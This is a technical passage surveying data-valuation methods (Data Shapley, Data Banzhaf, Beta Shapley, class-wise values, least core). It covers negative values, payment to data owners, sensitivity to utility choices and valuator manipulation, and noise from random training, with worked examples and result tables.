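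This explanation is plausible but not well established. The training set had 3,180 patients, or about 145 per centre, and a real age difference is harder to detect in a group that small. The reported p-value of 0.14 for Nottingham therefore does not show that there was no difference. Ghorbani and Zou also looked for a reason only after seeing an extreme value among 22 centres and three diseases. Even if they are right, there may be nothing wrong with Nottingham's records, and they might be the right data for training a model for use in Nottingham.

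*An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* gives a more general account of when unusual data have negative values. It assumes that utility depends smoothly on the mix of data in the pool, but not on the amount. If there are many owners, n in total, the Shapley value of owner i is approximately

φᵢ ≈ (mᵢ/m̄) · sᵢ · (log n)/n.

Here mᵢ is the size of the owner's dataset and m̄ is the average size. The signal sᵢ is positive if shifting the pool's mix towards this owner's data would raise utility, and negative if the shift would lower utility. A dataset with the same mix as the population has a signal of zero, so unusual datasets get both the highest and the lowest values for their size. The approximation error shrinks like 1/n. With 1,000 owners, log n is only about 7, so contributions to small coalitions can still determine the value's sign when the signal is weak.

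Whether a shift raises utility depends on who is in the validation set. Suppose a record from a minority group raises accuracy for that group by 10 points and lowers it for everyone else by 1. If the group makes up 5% of the validation set, the record's contribution is 0.05 × 10 − 0.95 × 1 = −0.45 points. If the group makes up 20%, the contribution is +1.2. The sign changes at about 9%, although the record's effect on each group stays the same. By linearity, the record's value is also an average of its values for the two groups, weighted by their shares of the validation set.

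Two of Ghorbani and Zou's experiments fit this pattern. In one, they valued training images for a gender classifier using a validation set balanced by sex and skin colour. Only 21% of the training images showed women. Every image with a negative value showed a man, and the most valuable 20% showed women. In the other, they valued demographic groups of patients for predicting hospital readmission, and racial minorities received lower values. Small groups may also receive lower values because they supply fewer records.

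Deleting low-valued data can make a dataset less representative. *A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards* (2025) reports that data from underrepresented groups often received low Data Shapley values. In one experiment with German credit records, removing more low-valued records worsened the balance between women and men. Removing records by their leave-one-out values generally had a smaller effect.

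The same problem arises with text. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) values training data while a language model learns, without retraining it on each coalition. In its experiment on the Pile, a large text collection that had already been curated several times, 16% of the training text received negative values. Some of this text was clearly poor, but several passages looked normal. The paper attributes their negative values to a mismatch with the validation text.

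Errors in the validation set can distort values too. In *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts* (2026), adding noise to validation examples mostly reduced positive values, but it also turned some negative values positive.

One way to tell unusual data from bad data is to recompute the values using validation examples that resemble it. A record that is only unusual should then receive a higher value, whereas a mislabeled one will probably still receive a negative value. This requires enough reliable examples of that kind, which the developer may not have.

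### Valuing an example within its own class

*CS-Shapley* (Schoch, Xu and Ji, 2022) changes the utility function to separate a training example's effect on accuracy in its own class from its effect on accuracy in other classes. A mislabelled cat picture might make a classifier worse at recognising cats but better at recognising dogs. If the gain is larger than the loss, the picture raises overall accuracy and looks helpful.

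For an example from a given class, let A be the number of correct predictions within that class and B the number in all other classes, each divided by the size of the whole validation set. The utility is

U = A · e^B.

Suppose A and B are both 0.40, so the utility is about 0.597. Adding one training example raises A to 0.41 and leaves B unchanged. Adding a different one instead lowers A to 0.39 and raises B to 0.42. Both raise overall accuracy by one percentage point, but the first raises the utility to 0.612 and the second lowers it to 0.594.

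Schoch and colleagues average an example's contributions over coalitions from its own class with Shapley weights, and over subsets of examples from the other classes with equal weights. They prove that, up to constants, their utility function is the only product of a function of accuracy within the class and a function of accuracy elsewhere that gives priority to accuracy within the class and adds up that accuracy across parts of the validation set, with accuracy elsewhere acting only as a multiplier. These requirements are axioms about what to measure, whereas Shapley's axioms take the utility function as given. Because each class has its own utility function, the original symmetry axiom no longer covers two examples from different classes.

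The method could protect rare classes. If the minority group in the earlier example were a class, the record that helps it by 10 points would raise the class-wise utility even if the class made up only 5% of the validation set. The method doesn't protect groups that the labels don't distinguish, such as women in a dataset labelled by credit risk.

Schoch and colleagues shuffled 20% of the labels in nine datasets and checked how well low values identified the shuffled labels. With logistic regression, class-wise values beat ordinary Data Shapley on seven datasets, though often by a small margin. Ordinary Data Shapley did better on the two datasets with more than two classes.

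Semmler and de Benito Delgado (2024), in *[Re] Classwise-Shapley values for data valuation*, repeated the experiments and got results less favourable to the class-wise method. In most cases, ordinary Data Shapley matched or beat it at finding corrupted labels. The class-wise method was clearly better on two datasets with very unequal class sizes, including one where it had lost in the original study. Data Banzhaf was poor at finding corrupted labels, although it was usually the best at finding the most helpful examples.

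The replication confirmed that some examples help overall performance while harming their own class. Some datasets had up to 40% as many of these examples as examples that helped both. But the class-wise method did not consistently gain more where such examples were common. The original diagnosis therefore seems right, but it doesn't explain well when the method works.

### Should an owner pay for harmful data?

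If a, b and c belong to different owners, a negative value seems to mean that the owner owes money. Efficiency requires the three values to sum to the model's worth, which is 16, but the Shapley values of a and b are about 9.17 each, or 18.33 together. The owners of a and b can be paid in full only if c's owner pays the difference of about 2.33.

Charging c's owner is hard to defend here. Without c, a and b would receive 7 each. Including c raises the total by 2 points, yet c's owner pays 2.33 and the other two gain 4.33 between them. They gain this much because they get credit for repairing the damage c does in small coalitions. For example, adding a to c alone is worth 13 points.

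The case for a charge is better when a record does the same harm to every coalition it joins. If it lowers each coalition's utility by 6, its Shapley value is −6, and the charge leaves everyone else with what they would have had without the record. But a buyer who knows the record is harmful can leave it out instead. A charge could deter people from submitting junk, but it could also deter honest owners, who can't know in advance how their data will score.

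The table compares several ways of dealing with c:

| Rule | a | b | c | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Shapley | 9.17 | 9.17 | −2.33 | 16 |
| Data Shapley, negative values set to zero | 9.17 | 9.17 | 0 | 18.33 |
| Zero Shapley | 9.17 | 9.17 | 0.67 | 19 |
| Absolute Shapley | 9.17 | 9.17 | 3.67 | 22 |
| Least core | 9.5 | 9.5 | −3 | 16 |
| Least core without negative payoffs | 8 | 8 | 0 | 16 |
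| Data Shapley, best subset as utility | 7.67 | 7.67 | 0.67 | 16 |

*Absolute Shapley Value* (Liu, 2020) proposes the two variants in the third and fourth rows. Before averaging the marginal contributions, Zero Shapley replaces each negative one with zero, and Absolute Shapley drops its minus sign. (The table divides Liu's sums by the number of players, to match the usual Shapley value.) Liu argues that a large effect in either direction shows that an example is important.

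In a test on Fisher's small dataset of iris flowers, logistic regression reached 100% accuracy when trained on the 35 examples with the highest ordinary Shapley values, and also when trained on the 35 with the lowest. Low-valued examples can therefore still be useful together. If Absolute Shapley were used to set payments, however, an owner could earn more by submitting more damaging labels.

The least core can also charge owners. It charges c 3 points because the game treats c's owner as losing 6 by leaving, but a real owner who stays out of the market loses nothing. Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado report that Yan and Procaccia's code barred negative payoffs, a constraint the replication left out. In this game, the constraint raises the required subsidy from 0.5 to 2 and lowers the payoffs to a and b by 1.5 points each. The constraint makes sense for payments, but it makes the payoffs less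 useful for cleaning data because harmful data can then tie with useless data at zero.

Si and Pei suggest a more natural way to avoid negative values. A buyer will often try different ways of using a dataset, so the utility of a coalition could be the score of the best subset of its data. The buyer can ignore extra data, so adding data never lowers utility and no semivalue can be negative. In the example, c alone is worth 0 instead of −6, and c with a is worth 10 instead of 7. Record c now adds something only when both a and b are present, and its owner receives 2/3 of a point. All four axioms still hold for the new utility. However, finding the best subset is difficult for a large dataset because it means solving a data selection problem for every coalition.

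## How far do the values depend on the choice of utility function?

Scoring each coalition by its best subset raises the payment to record c's owner from −2.33 to 0.67 points without violating any axiom. The axioms determine how to divide a utility function among the players, but not which function to use. Linearity, the axiom that comes closest to comparing utility functions, guarantees the same shares whether accuracy is a percentage or a fraction, because one is a multiple of the other. It doesn't guarantee the same shares if someone squares the score.

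Ghorbani and Zou call the values' dependence on the algorithm and the metric "reasonable and desirable", because the values then change with the model someone will use and the question they will ask it.

Some choices in the utility function can change the values without changing the final model. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, by Hannah Diehl and Ashia Wilson, points out that the learning task determines only what the algorithm does with the full dataset. Most semivalues also depend on a vast number of models that nobody will use, and the analyst has to decide how to train and score them. Their earlier workshop paper, *The surprising amount of arbitrariness in Shapley-value data valuation*, also says that the machine-learning task doesn't determine many of these decisions.

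### Three choices that the task leaves open

The clearest example of this choice is how to score coalitions too small to train on. Suppose an analyst fits a least-squares regression to 1,000 records with 100 features each. With fewer than 100 records, the regression has no unique solution. The analyst could score these coalitions using ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients and works with any number of records, because that is what one would have used with so little data. Or the analyst could score them the same as no data, because nobody would base decisions on so few records. Both choices are reasonable, and neither changes the model trained on all 1,000 records.

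The options lead to different values, though. Under the second option, the first 99 records to arrive get no credit, and the 100th gets credit for the whole improvement from all 100. Every record is equally likely to arrive 100th, so this part of the credit is spread almost evenly. Ridge regression gives more of it to the records that help small models most.

A lot of credit can depend on the choice of utility function. *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* models utility as a smooth function of the mix of data. In this model, an owner's marginal contribution shrinks roughly as 1/k, where k is the number of owners already present. With 1,000 owners, coalitions of fewer than 100 account for about 69% of the main term in the Shapley value, although they cover only a tenth of the possible coalition sizes.

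The second choice is how to scale the score. For a model that predicts a number, analysts often use the mean squared error or its square root. Both measures always rank models in the same order, but they can rank the owners' contributions differently.

Suppose three owners, a, b and c, hold data, and a model trained on none of it has a root error of 10. Training on a's data alone reduces the error to 8, and training on b's or c's alone reduces it to 9. With two owners' data, the error falls to 7 for a and b, 4 for a and c, and 2 for b and c. With all three, it falls to 1. The table shows each owner's percentage of the total when utility is the reduction in error.

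| Rule | Root error: a, b, c | Squared error: a, b, c |
|---|---|---|
| Data Shapley | 24, 30, 46 | 29, 27, 44 |
| Data Banzhaf | 25, 30, 45 | 30, 28, 42 |
| Leave-one-out | 10, 30, 60 | 5, 23, 73 |

Data Shapley and Data Banzhaf both rank b above a with the root error, but a above b with the squared error. Squaring magnifies improvements made while the error is still large. Reducing the root error from 10 to 8 cuts the squared error by 36, whereas reducing it from 2 to 1 cuts the squared error by only 3. This favors a, the most useful owner at the start.

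Increasing rescalings of the utility function can't change leave-one-out rankings, because these rank players by how poor the model is without them, and such rescalings preserve that order. They can still change the players' shares.

The third choice is the relative cost of false positives and false negatives. Diehl and Wilson use a score called net benefit:

NB = T − F · p/(1 − p)

Here T is the share of test examples that the model correctly labels as positive, F is the share it wrongly labels as positive, and p sets the penalty for a false positive. At p = 0.5 one false positive cancels out one true positive, and at p = 0.6 it cancels out one and a half. Suppose one training example contributes 3 points to T and 1.6 to F, while another contributes 1 point to T and nothing to F. The first is worth more than the second at p = 0.5 (1.4 against 1) but less at p = 0.6 (0.6 against 1).

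Some of these choices are more arbitrary than others. A hospital can estimate what a false alarm costs, and a company that knows how its revenue depends on prediction error can work out whether to square the error. Ghorbani and Zou's reply is still somewhat convincing for such choices, because the score should reflect facts about how people use the model, even if nobody knows them precisely. But if a project always had 1,000 records, no such fact determines how to score a model trained on only 80 of them.

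### How much the payouts move

Diehl and Wilson tested three classification and two regression tasks, favouring datasets about medical and social outcomes. They varied one choice at a time:

- For small coalitions, they tried minimum sizes of up to 10% of the dataset and gave anything smaller the score of an untrained model.
- For the regression tasks, they compared squared error with its root.
- For the classification tasks, they tried 100 values of p between 0.5 and 0.6.

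When the Shapley payouts were scaled so that the average example received 1, the choice of minimum coalition size could shift the median example's payout in the credit dataset by about 5, measured as the gap between its highest and lowest payout. For some examples the shift was as large as 15.

Two features of the design make these numbers look larger. If the full dataset barely improves on the untrained model, the average payment is tiny, so modest changes are large multiples of it. The payments are also estimated from sampled coalitions, so the gap between the highest and lowest includes some sampling error. However, varying all the choices together could produce larger shifts than varying any one alone.

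Diehl and Wilson also drew random groups containing 10% of the data and found that a valuator could raise a whole group's payout, because its members' gains and losses did not cancel out. This matters for payment, since a data owner usually holds many examples.

The effect on data selection was smaller. If an analyst discarded the lowest-ranked 10% of examples, between 2% and 5% of all examples would be discarded under some utility functions and kept under others, across the datasets and choices tested. In a dataset of 1,000, that is 20 to 50 examples, compared with 100 discarded. These examples are borderline by definition, so the effect on the final model might be slight, but a contributor whose data was discarded would have reason to object.

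### Searching for a favourable utility

A biased valuator can look for the choices that most favour a particular contributor. This costs little extra because the expensive part is training the models, and the same trained models can serve many utility functions. For the minimum coalition size, the search works as follows:

1. For each example and each coalition size, draw random coalitions that leave the example out. Train and score a model on each coalition, then again with the example added.
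2. Store the average score with and without the example at each size.
3. For each possible minimum size, replace the stored averages for smaller coalitions with the untrained model's score, and recalculate all the values.
4. Keep the minimum size that gives the favoured contributor the highest total.

Only the first step trains any models, and an honest valuator has to do that anyway.

The valuator could also choose a different training rule for each small size. With three defensible rules for each of 20 sizes, there are about 3.5 billion combinations. But the contributor's total is a sum of separate amounts for each size, so the valuator can pick the best rule for each size independently and check only 60 options.

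To see what makes a rule favourable, suppose the contributor owns g examples, of which l are in a coalition S. In the sum of the contributor's values, the score U(S) has the coefficient

l · w(|S| − 1) − (g − l) · w(|S|),

where w(s) is the semivalue's weight on one coalition of s players. (Diehl and Wilson's proof has a slip in the second term.) For Data Shapley, this is positive exactly when the contributor's examples make up a larger share of S than of the full dataset. A biased valuator therefore wants a training rule that does well on coalitions rich in the contributor's data and badly on the others.

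Searching over the penalty for errors is even easier. By linearity, an example's value for net benefit is its value for T minus p/(1 − p) times its value for F. The contributor's total is therefore linear in the penalty, so its maximum is at one end of the permitted range, and the valuator only has to compare p = 0.5 and p = 0.6. Linearity makes this manipulation simpler, although it also stops an operator from moving money between clinics by merging two ledgers.

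Outsiders would find this hard to detect, because each utility function on the list is defensible by itself. Diehl and Wilson note that the same search can also be used honestly. A valuator could use it to find the highest and lowest payout each contributor might receive, and publish the range.

### Which rule is steadiest?

Data Banzhaf gives small coalitions very little weight, so their scores hardly affect its rankings. In Diehl and Wilson's experiments, it was far more stable than Data Shapley when they varied the minimum coalition size, but about as unstable when they varied the scaling of the score or the penalty for errors.

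Leave-one-out avoids the small-coalition problem, but a different metric or test set can still change its ranking of the data. It needs so few training runs that an analyst can easily repeat it with other utility functions, either to check the ranking or to pick the one they prefer.

*On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation*, by Mélissa Tamine and colleagues, is more favourable to Data Banzhaf. They trained logistic regressions on 100 examples from each of eight datasets and ranked the examples by their value for accuracy and for F1. They used the same random orders of arrival for both metrics to keep sampling differences from affecting the comparison. The table shows the Kendall correlation between the two rankings on four of the datasets. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and −1 means they are reversed.

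| Dataset | Data Shapley | Beta(4,1) | Data Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Titanic | −0.19 | −0.17 | 0.94 |
| Credit | −0.47 | −0.44 | 0.87 |
| Pol | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.40 |

On the credit data, examples with high Data Shapley values for accuracy tended to have low values for F1. Neither metric is the correct one for the task, so the analyst has no good reason to prefer either ranking.

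Changing the model can affect Data Shapley rankings less than changing the performance metric. On the Titanic data, the rankings from logistic regression and a small neural network had a Spearman correlation of 0.71, while those from accuracy and F1 had a correlation of −0.20. On the breast data, changing the model had the larger effect, with correlations of 0.62 between models and 0.99 between metrics.

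### A geometric measure of robustness

Tamine and colleagues also propose a way to measure this sensitivity across a family of metrics. For a given semivalue, they plot each training example as a point with two coordinates. The first is the example's value when utility is λ, the share of test examples that are true positives. The second is its value when utility is γ, the share of test examples that the model labels as positive.

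Accuracy equals 2λ − γ plus a constant, so by linearity an example's value for accuracy is twice its first coordinate minus its second. Other metrics combine the coordinates in different proportions. Each metric therefore corresponds to a direction in the plane and ranks the examples by their order along it. F1 is a ratio, so it fits this form only approximately. Tamine and colleagues approximate it around a classifier that makes no positive predictions. A good classifier behaves very differently, but they report that the approximation works well in experiments.

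Now turn the direction gradually. Whenever it passes through a right angle to the line joining two points, those two examples swap places in the ranking. The measure is

R_p = (average angle needed to cause p swaps) / 45°,

where the average covers all starting directions. The maximum is 1, which occurs when all the points lie on one line through the origin. The order then changes only when the direction crosses a right angle to that line, which is 45° away on average. With 100 examples, 500 swaps affect about a tenth of all pairs and lower the Kendall correlation from 1 to 0.8.

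For 500 swaps, Data Banzhaf had the highest score on all eight datasets. On the Titanic data it scored 0.44, while Data Shapley and Beta(4,1) both scored 0.058. These scores mean an average turn of about 20° for Data Banzhaf and less than 3° for the other two. On the credit data, Data Banzhaf scored 0.82, Data Shapley 0.084 and Beta(4,1) 0.091. But for 1,000 swaps on the breast data, Data Banzhaf had the lowest score by a small margin.

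Tamine and colleagues explain Data Banzhaf's advantage by coalition size. On the Titanic data, the examples' contributions to λ and γ agree most closely in medium-sized coalitions, where Data Banzhaf puts nearly all its weight. On the breast data, the contributions agree at every size, so the three rules perform similarly.

On the Pol dataset, Data Banzhaf scores best on the measure, at 0.19 against 0.09 for the other two, yet it had the lowest correlation between accuracy and F1. The measure also doesn't apply to log-loss, which penalises confident mistakes and isn't a function of λ and γ. The correlation between Data Banzhaf's rankings by accuracy and by log-loss ranged from −0.53 to 0.38 across the eight datasets. The lowest value was on the Cpu dataset, where the correlation for Data Shapley was 0.55.

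R² is a linear rescaling of squared error, so by linearity the two metrics should give identical rankings and a robustness of 1. But Tamine and colleagues report a robustness of 0.70 for Data Shapley on California housing data. Something other than the choice of metric must have affected this regression result, perhaps the score of the empty coalition.

It isn't clear why Diehl and Wilson found Data Banzhaf no steadier than Data Shapley when the penalty for errors changed. In the geometric picture, moving p from 0.5 to 0.6 turns the direction by only about 4°, which should rarely change a Data Banzhaf ranking. The two teams used different datasets and measures, but there may be another reason. Suppose adding an example leads a model to make more positive predictions, and half of the additional ones are right, so accuracy stays the same. If many examples have this effect to different degrees,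 their points lie along a line at right angles to the direction for accuracy, and even a small turn can reverse their order. An average over all directions would miss this, since few of those directions correspond to metrics people use.

### Data preparation and the validation set

Data values also depend on how analysts prepare the data before training. In *A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards*, Keziah Naggita and Julienne LaChance deleted entries from nine tabular datasets and handled the gaps with 12 standard methods. On survey data about contraception, they compared Data Shapley rankings after two of these methods, one of which drops the incomplete columns. The Kendall correlation between the rankings was only 0.32. Values also changed for records that had no missing entries.

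Naggita and LaChance describe such rank changes as statistically significant, but their test shows only that the rankings are related. The low correlation is better evidence that the rankings differ, although sampling error in the values could explain part of it. Filling gaps differently also changes the final model, so Ghorbani and Zou could accept some of this variation. It is harder to accept in a market, where, as Naggita and LaChance point out, a buyer who controls data preparation could use that control to push prices down.

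The choice of validation set can have a more systematic effect. *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts* examines nearest-neighbour models, in which noise in a validation example changes which training examples are closest to it and so receive credit. Noise pushes the training examples' values towards zero when the validation example is near the boundary between classes, and mainly reduces the number of training examples with positive values when it is farther away. The paper proposes a correction that restores the original spread and share of positive values, but calculating it requires the clean validation set, which could be used directly instead.

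### Reporting the choices

Naggita and LaChance propose that every use of data values come with a DValCard, a short document modelled on the datasheets and model cards that some developers already publish. Their template has six sections:

- an introduction with contact details, version and date
- a flowchart showing where valuation takes place in the development process
- the origin and preparation of the data
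- the valuation method, learning algorithm, performance metric and evaluation data
- a summary of the values and of which examples the analyst kept or removed
- ethical, legal and environmental considerations, with recommendations

Their sample card shows why this could be useful. It covers 1,600 handwritten digits valued with Gradient Shapley. After the analyst removed the lowest-valued 20%, the digit 5 made up only 0.2% of the remaining data, down from about 10%, and accuracy fell. The card lists both problems, along with advice not to use the method to select data for this task.

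The sample card doesn't state how the method scored an untrained model or very small training sets, which matters a great deal for Data Shapley. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* treats data values as relative to both a utility function and a set of coalition weights, and a card should specify both in full. Even a complete card describes only the utility function the valuator finally chose, so someone who tried 100 and kept the most convenient could still fill it in truthfully. Naggita and LaChance acknowledge that it may be hard to persuade people to adopt the cards, or to enforce their use. They suggest that setting contributors' pay in advance, independently of any model, may often be fairer.

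Diehl and Wilson doubt that transparency is enough while the valuator remains free to choose the utility function. They suggest agreeing on the function with the people affected, which would give contributors a say. Alternatively, each field could set standards that limit the acceptable choices, so that a biased valuator would have fewer options to search.

However, *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (2026) warns that contributors who can see the entire valuation function will tailor their data to it. It recommends making the values depend on something contributors can't see, such as a held-out validation set. A market could publish the algorithm, the metric and the treatment of small coalitions before any data arrive, but have an independent party hold the validation set until the market has settled the payments.

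## What happens to the values when training is random?

Two runs of the same valuation can produce different values even when they use the same utility function. A neural network starts from random parameters and is trained on small, randomly ordered batches of examples. Training it again on the same coalition with a different random seed gives a different model and usually a different accuracy. The utility of a coalition is therefore a random variable, and each training run gives one draw of it.

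Suppose training on 2,000 images raises accuracy by 40 points, so the average Shapley value is 0.02 points. Suppose also that accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point. A measured marginal contribution is the difference in accuracy between two separately trained models, so its standard deviation is about 1.4 points. The noise in a single measurement is about 70 times the average value.

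*Data Banzhaf*, by Jiachen Wang and Ruoxi Jia, tests how random training affects the ranking of data by value. They gave 10% of 2,000 CIFAR-10 images wrong labels, then calculated the images' values five times, using the same coalitions and changing only the training seeds. The average Spearman correlation between the rankings was about 0.001 for leave-one-out, 0.038 for Data Shapley and 0.856 for Data Banzhaf. Under leave-one-out and Data Shapley, fewer than 10% of the images in the top half of any one run were in the top half of all five. Random rankings would give about 6%.

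### Training noise and sampling error

Estimated values also vary because analysts can train on only a small sample of the coalitions. appliedAI's *variance reduced data shapley*, a short review of a newer estimator, distinguishes this sampling error from noise in the utilities. Sampling error would remain even if training were deterministic. Random training also makes leave-one-out values noisy, although computing them requires no sampling of coalitions.

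Research on estimators often considers sampling error alone. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* assumes that the utility of every sampled coalition is known exactly. It shows that many estimators, including the one for Data Banzhaf, use an approximation to the utility function, sometimes only implicitly, and that their main error depends on the gaps between the two. A better approximation reduces these gaps and therefore the error. But no approximation can predict how a random seed will affect the utility, so part of each gap would remain when training is noisy.

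With a fixed number of training runs, it is usually better to try new coalitions than to repeat old ones. Let V be the variance of a player's true marginal contributions across the sampled coalitions, and σ² the variance of one model's score across seeds. Averaging one measurement from each of m coalitions gives an error variance of (V + 2σ²)/m. Measuring m/k coalitions k times each gives (kV + 2σ²)/m, which is larger whenever V is positive and k is greater than 1.

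The number of measurements per image also complicates Wang and Jia's comparison. They allowed each rule 50,000 samples. For Data Shapley with 2,000 images, this presumably means about 25 random orders, with one measurement per image in each. The Banzhaf estimator uses all 50,000 scores for every image. If the noise is independent between coalitions, this alone makes the seed noise in each value about 32 times smaller. Much of the difference between 0.038 and 0.856 may therefore come from the estimator rather than the Banzhaf weights. Wang and Jia acknowledge that the results depend on the estimators, and used the best-known one for each rule.

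Exact Shapley values would be much steadier. If someone could train a model on every coalition, independent noise would leave an error of only about 2σ/n in each value. In the example with 2,000 images, that is 0.001 points, or a twentieth of the average value.

### What linearity buys

Wang and Jia redefine the utility of a coalition as its expected score over all seeds, written E[U(S)]. For any semivalue, linearity then gives

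φᵢ(E[U]) = E[φᵢ(U)].

The value in the expected game equals the average of the values in the noisy games. An analyst can therefore train once per coalition, calculate the values, repeat with new seeds and average the results. With more repetitions, this average approaches the values in the expected game, although the ranking from any single run may be poor.

The least core lacks this property. Suppose owners A and B always achieve 10 together, and B achieves nothing alone. A alone achieves 8 with half of the seeds and 0 with the other half, for which training fails. The table lists the payments to A and B.

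| Rule | A alone achieves 8 | A alone achieves 0 | Average of these payments | Payments in the average game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Shapley | 9, 1 | 5, 5 | 7, 3 | 7, 3 |
| Egalitarian least core | 8, 2 | 5, 5 | 6.5, 3.5 | 5, 5 |

In the average game, A alone scores 4, so an equal split satisfies every coalition. Someone who solves the least core separately for each seed and averages the resulting values will overvalue A by 1.5, however many seeds they use. To avoid this, they must average each coalition's scores across seeds before solving for the values, which requires several training runs on the same coalitions.

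### The case for small coalitions

*Beta Shapley* addresses another kind of randomness, the noise that comes from which other examples happen to be in the dataset. Kwon and Zou's main experiments use logistic regression, which has essentially no seed noise.

Let Δⱼ be an example's average contribution to coalitions of j − 1 others. For coalitions that are small relative to the dataset, Kwon and Zou prove that

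Var(Δⱼ) ≈ j² · ζ₁ / n,

where ζ₁ measures how much the expected contribution depends on any one of the other examples. The j² suggests that noise grows quickly with coalition size. However, ζ₁ also depends on j and may shrink as coalitions grow, so the formula alone doesn't prove that the signal gets weaker relative to the noise.

The experiments are better evidence. In simulated datasets of 500 points, the signal-to-noise ratio generally fell as coalitions grew, for both regression and classification. Kwon and Zou also looked for real labelling errors in the CIFAR-100 test set, using pairs of easily confused classes. Beta(16,1), which favours small coalitions, was best at finding them, though its average F1 score was only 0.225. When they trained on a quarter of the data, sampling examples in proportion to their positive values, Beta(16,1) and Beta(4,1) both averaged 75.7% accuracy over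 15 datasets, compared with 74.9% for Data Shapley and 72.2% for random sampling.

Data Shapley did slightly better when Kwon and Zou removed the lowest-valued examples from the full dataset. They attribute this to Data Shapley's greater weight on large coalitions, which are closer to the full dataset. Contributions to large coalitions may be noisy, but analysts need to know them for some purposes.

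### The safety margin

Wang and Jia make no assumption about how training noise behaves. They ask how much noise it would take, in the worst case, to reverse the order of two examples that the true utilities clearly separate. For examples i and j, any semivalue with weights p(s) gives

φᵢ − φⱼ = Σ [p(|S|) + p(|S| + 1)] · [U(S ∪ {i}) − U(S ∪ {j})],

with the sum running over coalitions S that contain neither. They define the safety margin in three steps:

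1. Consider only utility functions for which adding i instead of j raises the score by at least τ on average, at every coalition size.
2. Measure noise by its total size, which is the square root of the sum of squared errors over all 2ⁿ coalitions.
3. Find the smallest noise that could make the two values equal or reverse their order, for the least favourable of these utility functions.

Noise reverses the order of two data points most easily when it is largest on the coalitions with the most weight. A little noise can reverse a leave-one-out ranking because leave-one-out puts all its weight on the full dataset and the n coalitions of size n − 1. The Banzhaf value weights all coalitions equally, so none is especially sensitive to noise, and Wang and Jia prove that it has the largest safety margin of all semivalues.

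| Rule | Safety margin | 10 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | τ | τ | τ |
| Data Shapley | τ(n − 1) / √(Σ 1/C(n−2, s)), s from 0 to n − 2 | 5.8τ | 70τ |
| Data Banzhaf | τ · 2^(n/2 − 1) | 16τ | about 6 × 10¹⁴ τ |

Other rules have the same margin as the Banzhaf value. The formula for φᵢ − φⱼ depends only on sums of neighbouring weights, so a rule that ignored every coalition with an odd number of members would do equally well. Wang and Jia mention such rules in an appendix and see no natural reason to use one.

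The enormous margin for 100 examples offers less protection than its size suggests, because the total noise also grows exponentially with the number of examples, n. If the typical error per coalition is σ, the total is σ · 2^(n/2), so the order of the two examples is guaranteed only if σ is below τ/2. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee when the noise is larger than the difference between two examples, which was the original problem. Data Banzhaf can still work well in that case if errors on different coalitions largely cancel out, as independent errors do.

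Wang and Jia call the worst-case guarantee a limitation because their definition allows noise to be arbitrary or even adversarial. They chose this guarantee because the real distribution of the noise is very hard to analyse. They could not derive a usable formula even for a linear regression with one parameter and a random starting point.

To test ordinary training noise, they also trained k models on each sampled coalition, averaged the scores, and compared each rule's resulting ranking with its ranking at k = 50. On 200 examples from the CPU dataset and 500 CIFAR-10 images, Data Banzhaf stayed closer to its k = 50 ranking than the other semivalues and the least core did to theirs. As in the earlier test, the comparison is complicated because the estimators reuse the training runs to different degrees.

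### Two remedies with conflicting assumptions

Beta(16,1) and Data Banzhaf both depart from Data Shapley to reduce noise, but Beta(16,1) favours small coalitions and Data Banzhaf favours mid-sized ones. The safety margin assumes a difference of at least τ at every coalition size. If differences nearly vanish at some sizes, as they did between clean and mislabelled examples in Kwon and Zou's largest coalitions, τ is close to zero and the theorem guarantees very little.

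In theory, Data Banzhaf benefits from averaging over a vast number of mid-sized coalitions, but an analyst with 50,000 training runs can average over only 50,000 of them. A training run on a small coalition is more informative than one on a mid-sized coalition if it shows a larger difference between good and bad examples for the same seed noise. This advantage disappears when coalitions are so small that training fails.

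### Stable rankings can be wrong

A rule that ranked examples by file name would give the same order in every run. A stable ranking is therefore useful only if it also contains the right information.

Wang and Jia tested how well each method finds mislabelled examples by flipping 10% of the labels in 13 datasets and training neural networks. They marked the lowest-valued 10% of examples as mislabelled, so random guessing would have an F1 score of about 0.1. Data Banzhaf did best on six datasets, Data Shapley on three, Beta(4,1) on three and leave-one-out on one. On the Fraud dataset, Data Shapley scored 0.65 and Data Banzhaf 0.47. Data Banzhaf's overall advantage in accuracy is much smaller than its advantage in stability.

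In *Robust Data Valuation with Weighted Banzhaf Values*, Li and Yu (2023) show that the ordinary Banzhaf value is often not the most stable either. In a weighted Banzhaf value, each other example joins the coalition with a fixed probability w. The ordinary version, Data Banzhaf, uses w = 0.5. Li and Yu tried 21 values of w and reported results for 20 datasets, mostly with 1,000 examples each and 20% of the labels flipped. They used 400,000 training runs for each rule, and trained each model for a single pass through its data. Data Banzhaf had the most consistent rankings on only one of the 20 datasets.

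The most stable choice of w was also usually not the most accurate. These are the results for one dataset, 2dplanes:

| Rule | Correlation of rankings between runs | F1 score for flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Data Shapley | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| Beta(16,1) | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Data Banzhaf | 0.84 | 0.35 |
| Weighted Banzhaf, w = 0.80 | 0.95 | not reported in the comparison |
| Weighted Banzhaf, w = 0.05 | not reported in the comparison | 0.61 |

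This dataset is unusual, since Data Banzhaf found flipped labels better than Data Shapley on 18 of the 20 datasets. But Beta(16,1) beat Data Banzhaf on seven, though its rankings were less stable on six of those. The best weight for finding flipped labels was w = 0.05 on 13 datasets. With 1,000 examples, this means coalitions of about 50, which supports Kwon and Zou's preference for small coalitions. On the bioresponse dataset, the most stable choice was w = 0, which judges each example by a model trained on that example alone. Its rankings had a correlation of 0.997 between runs.

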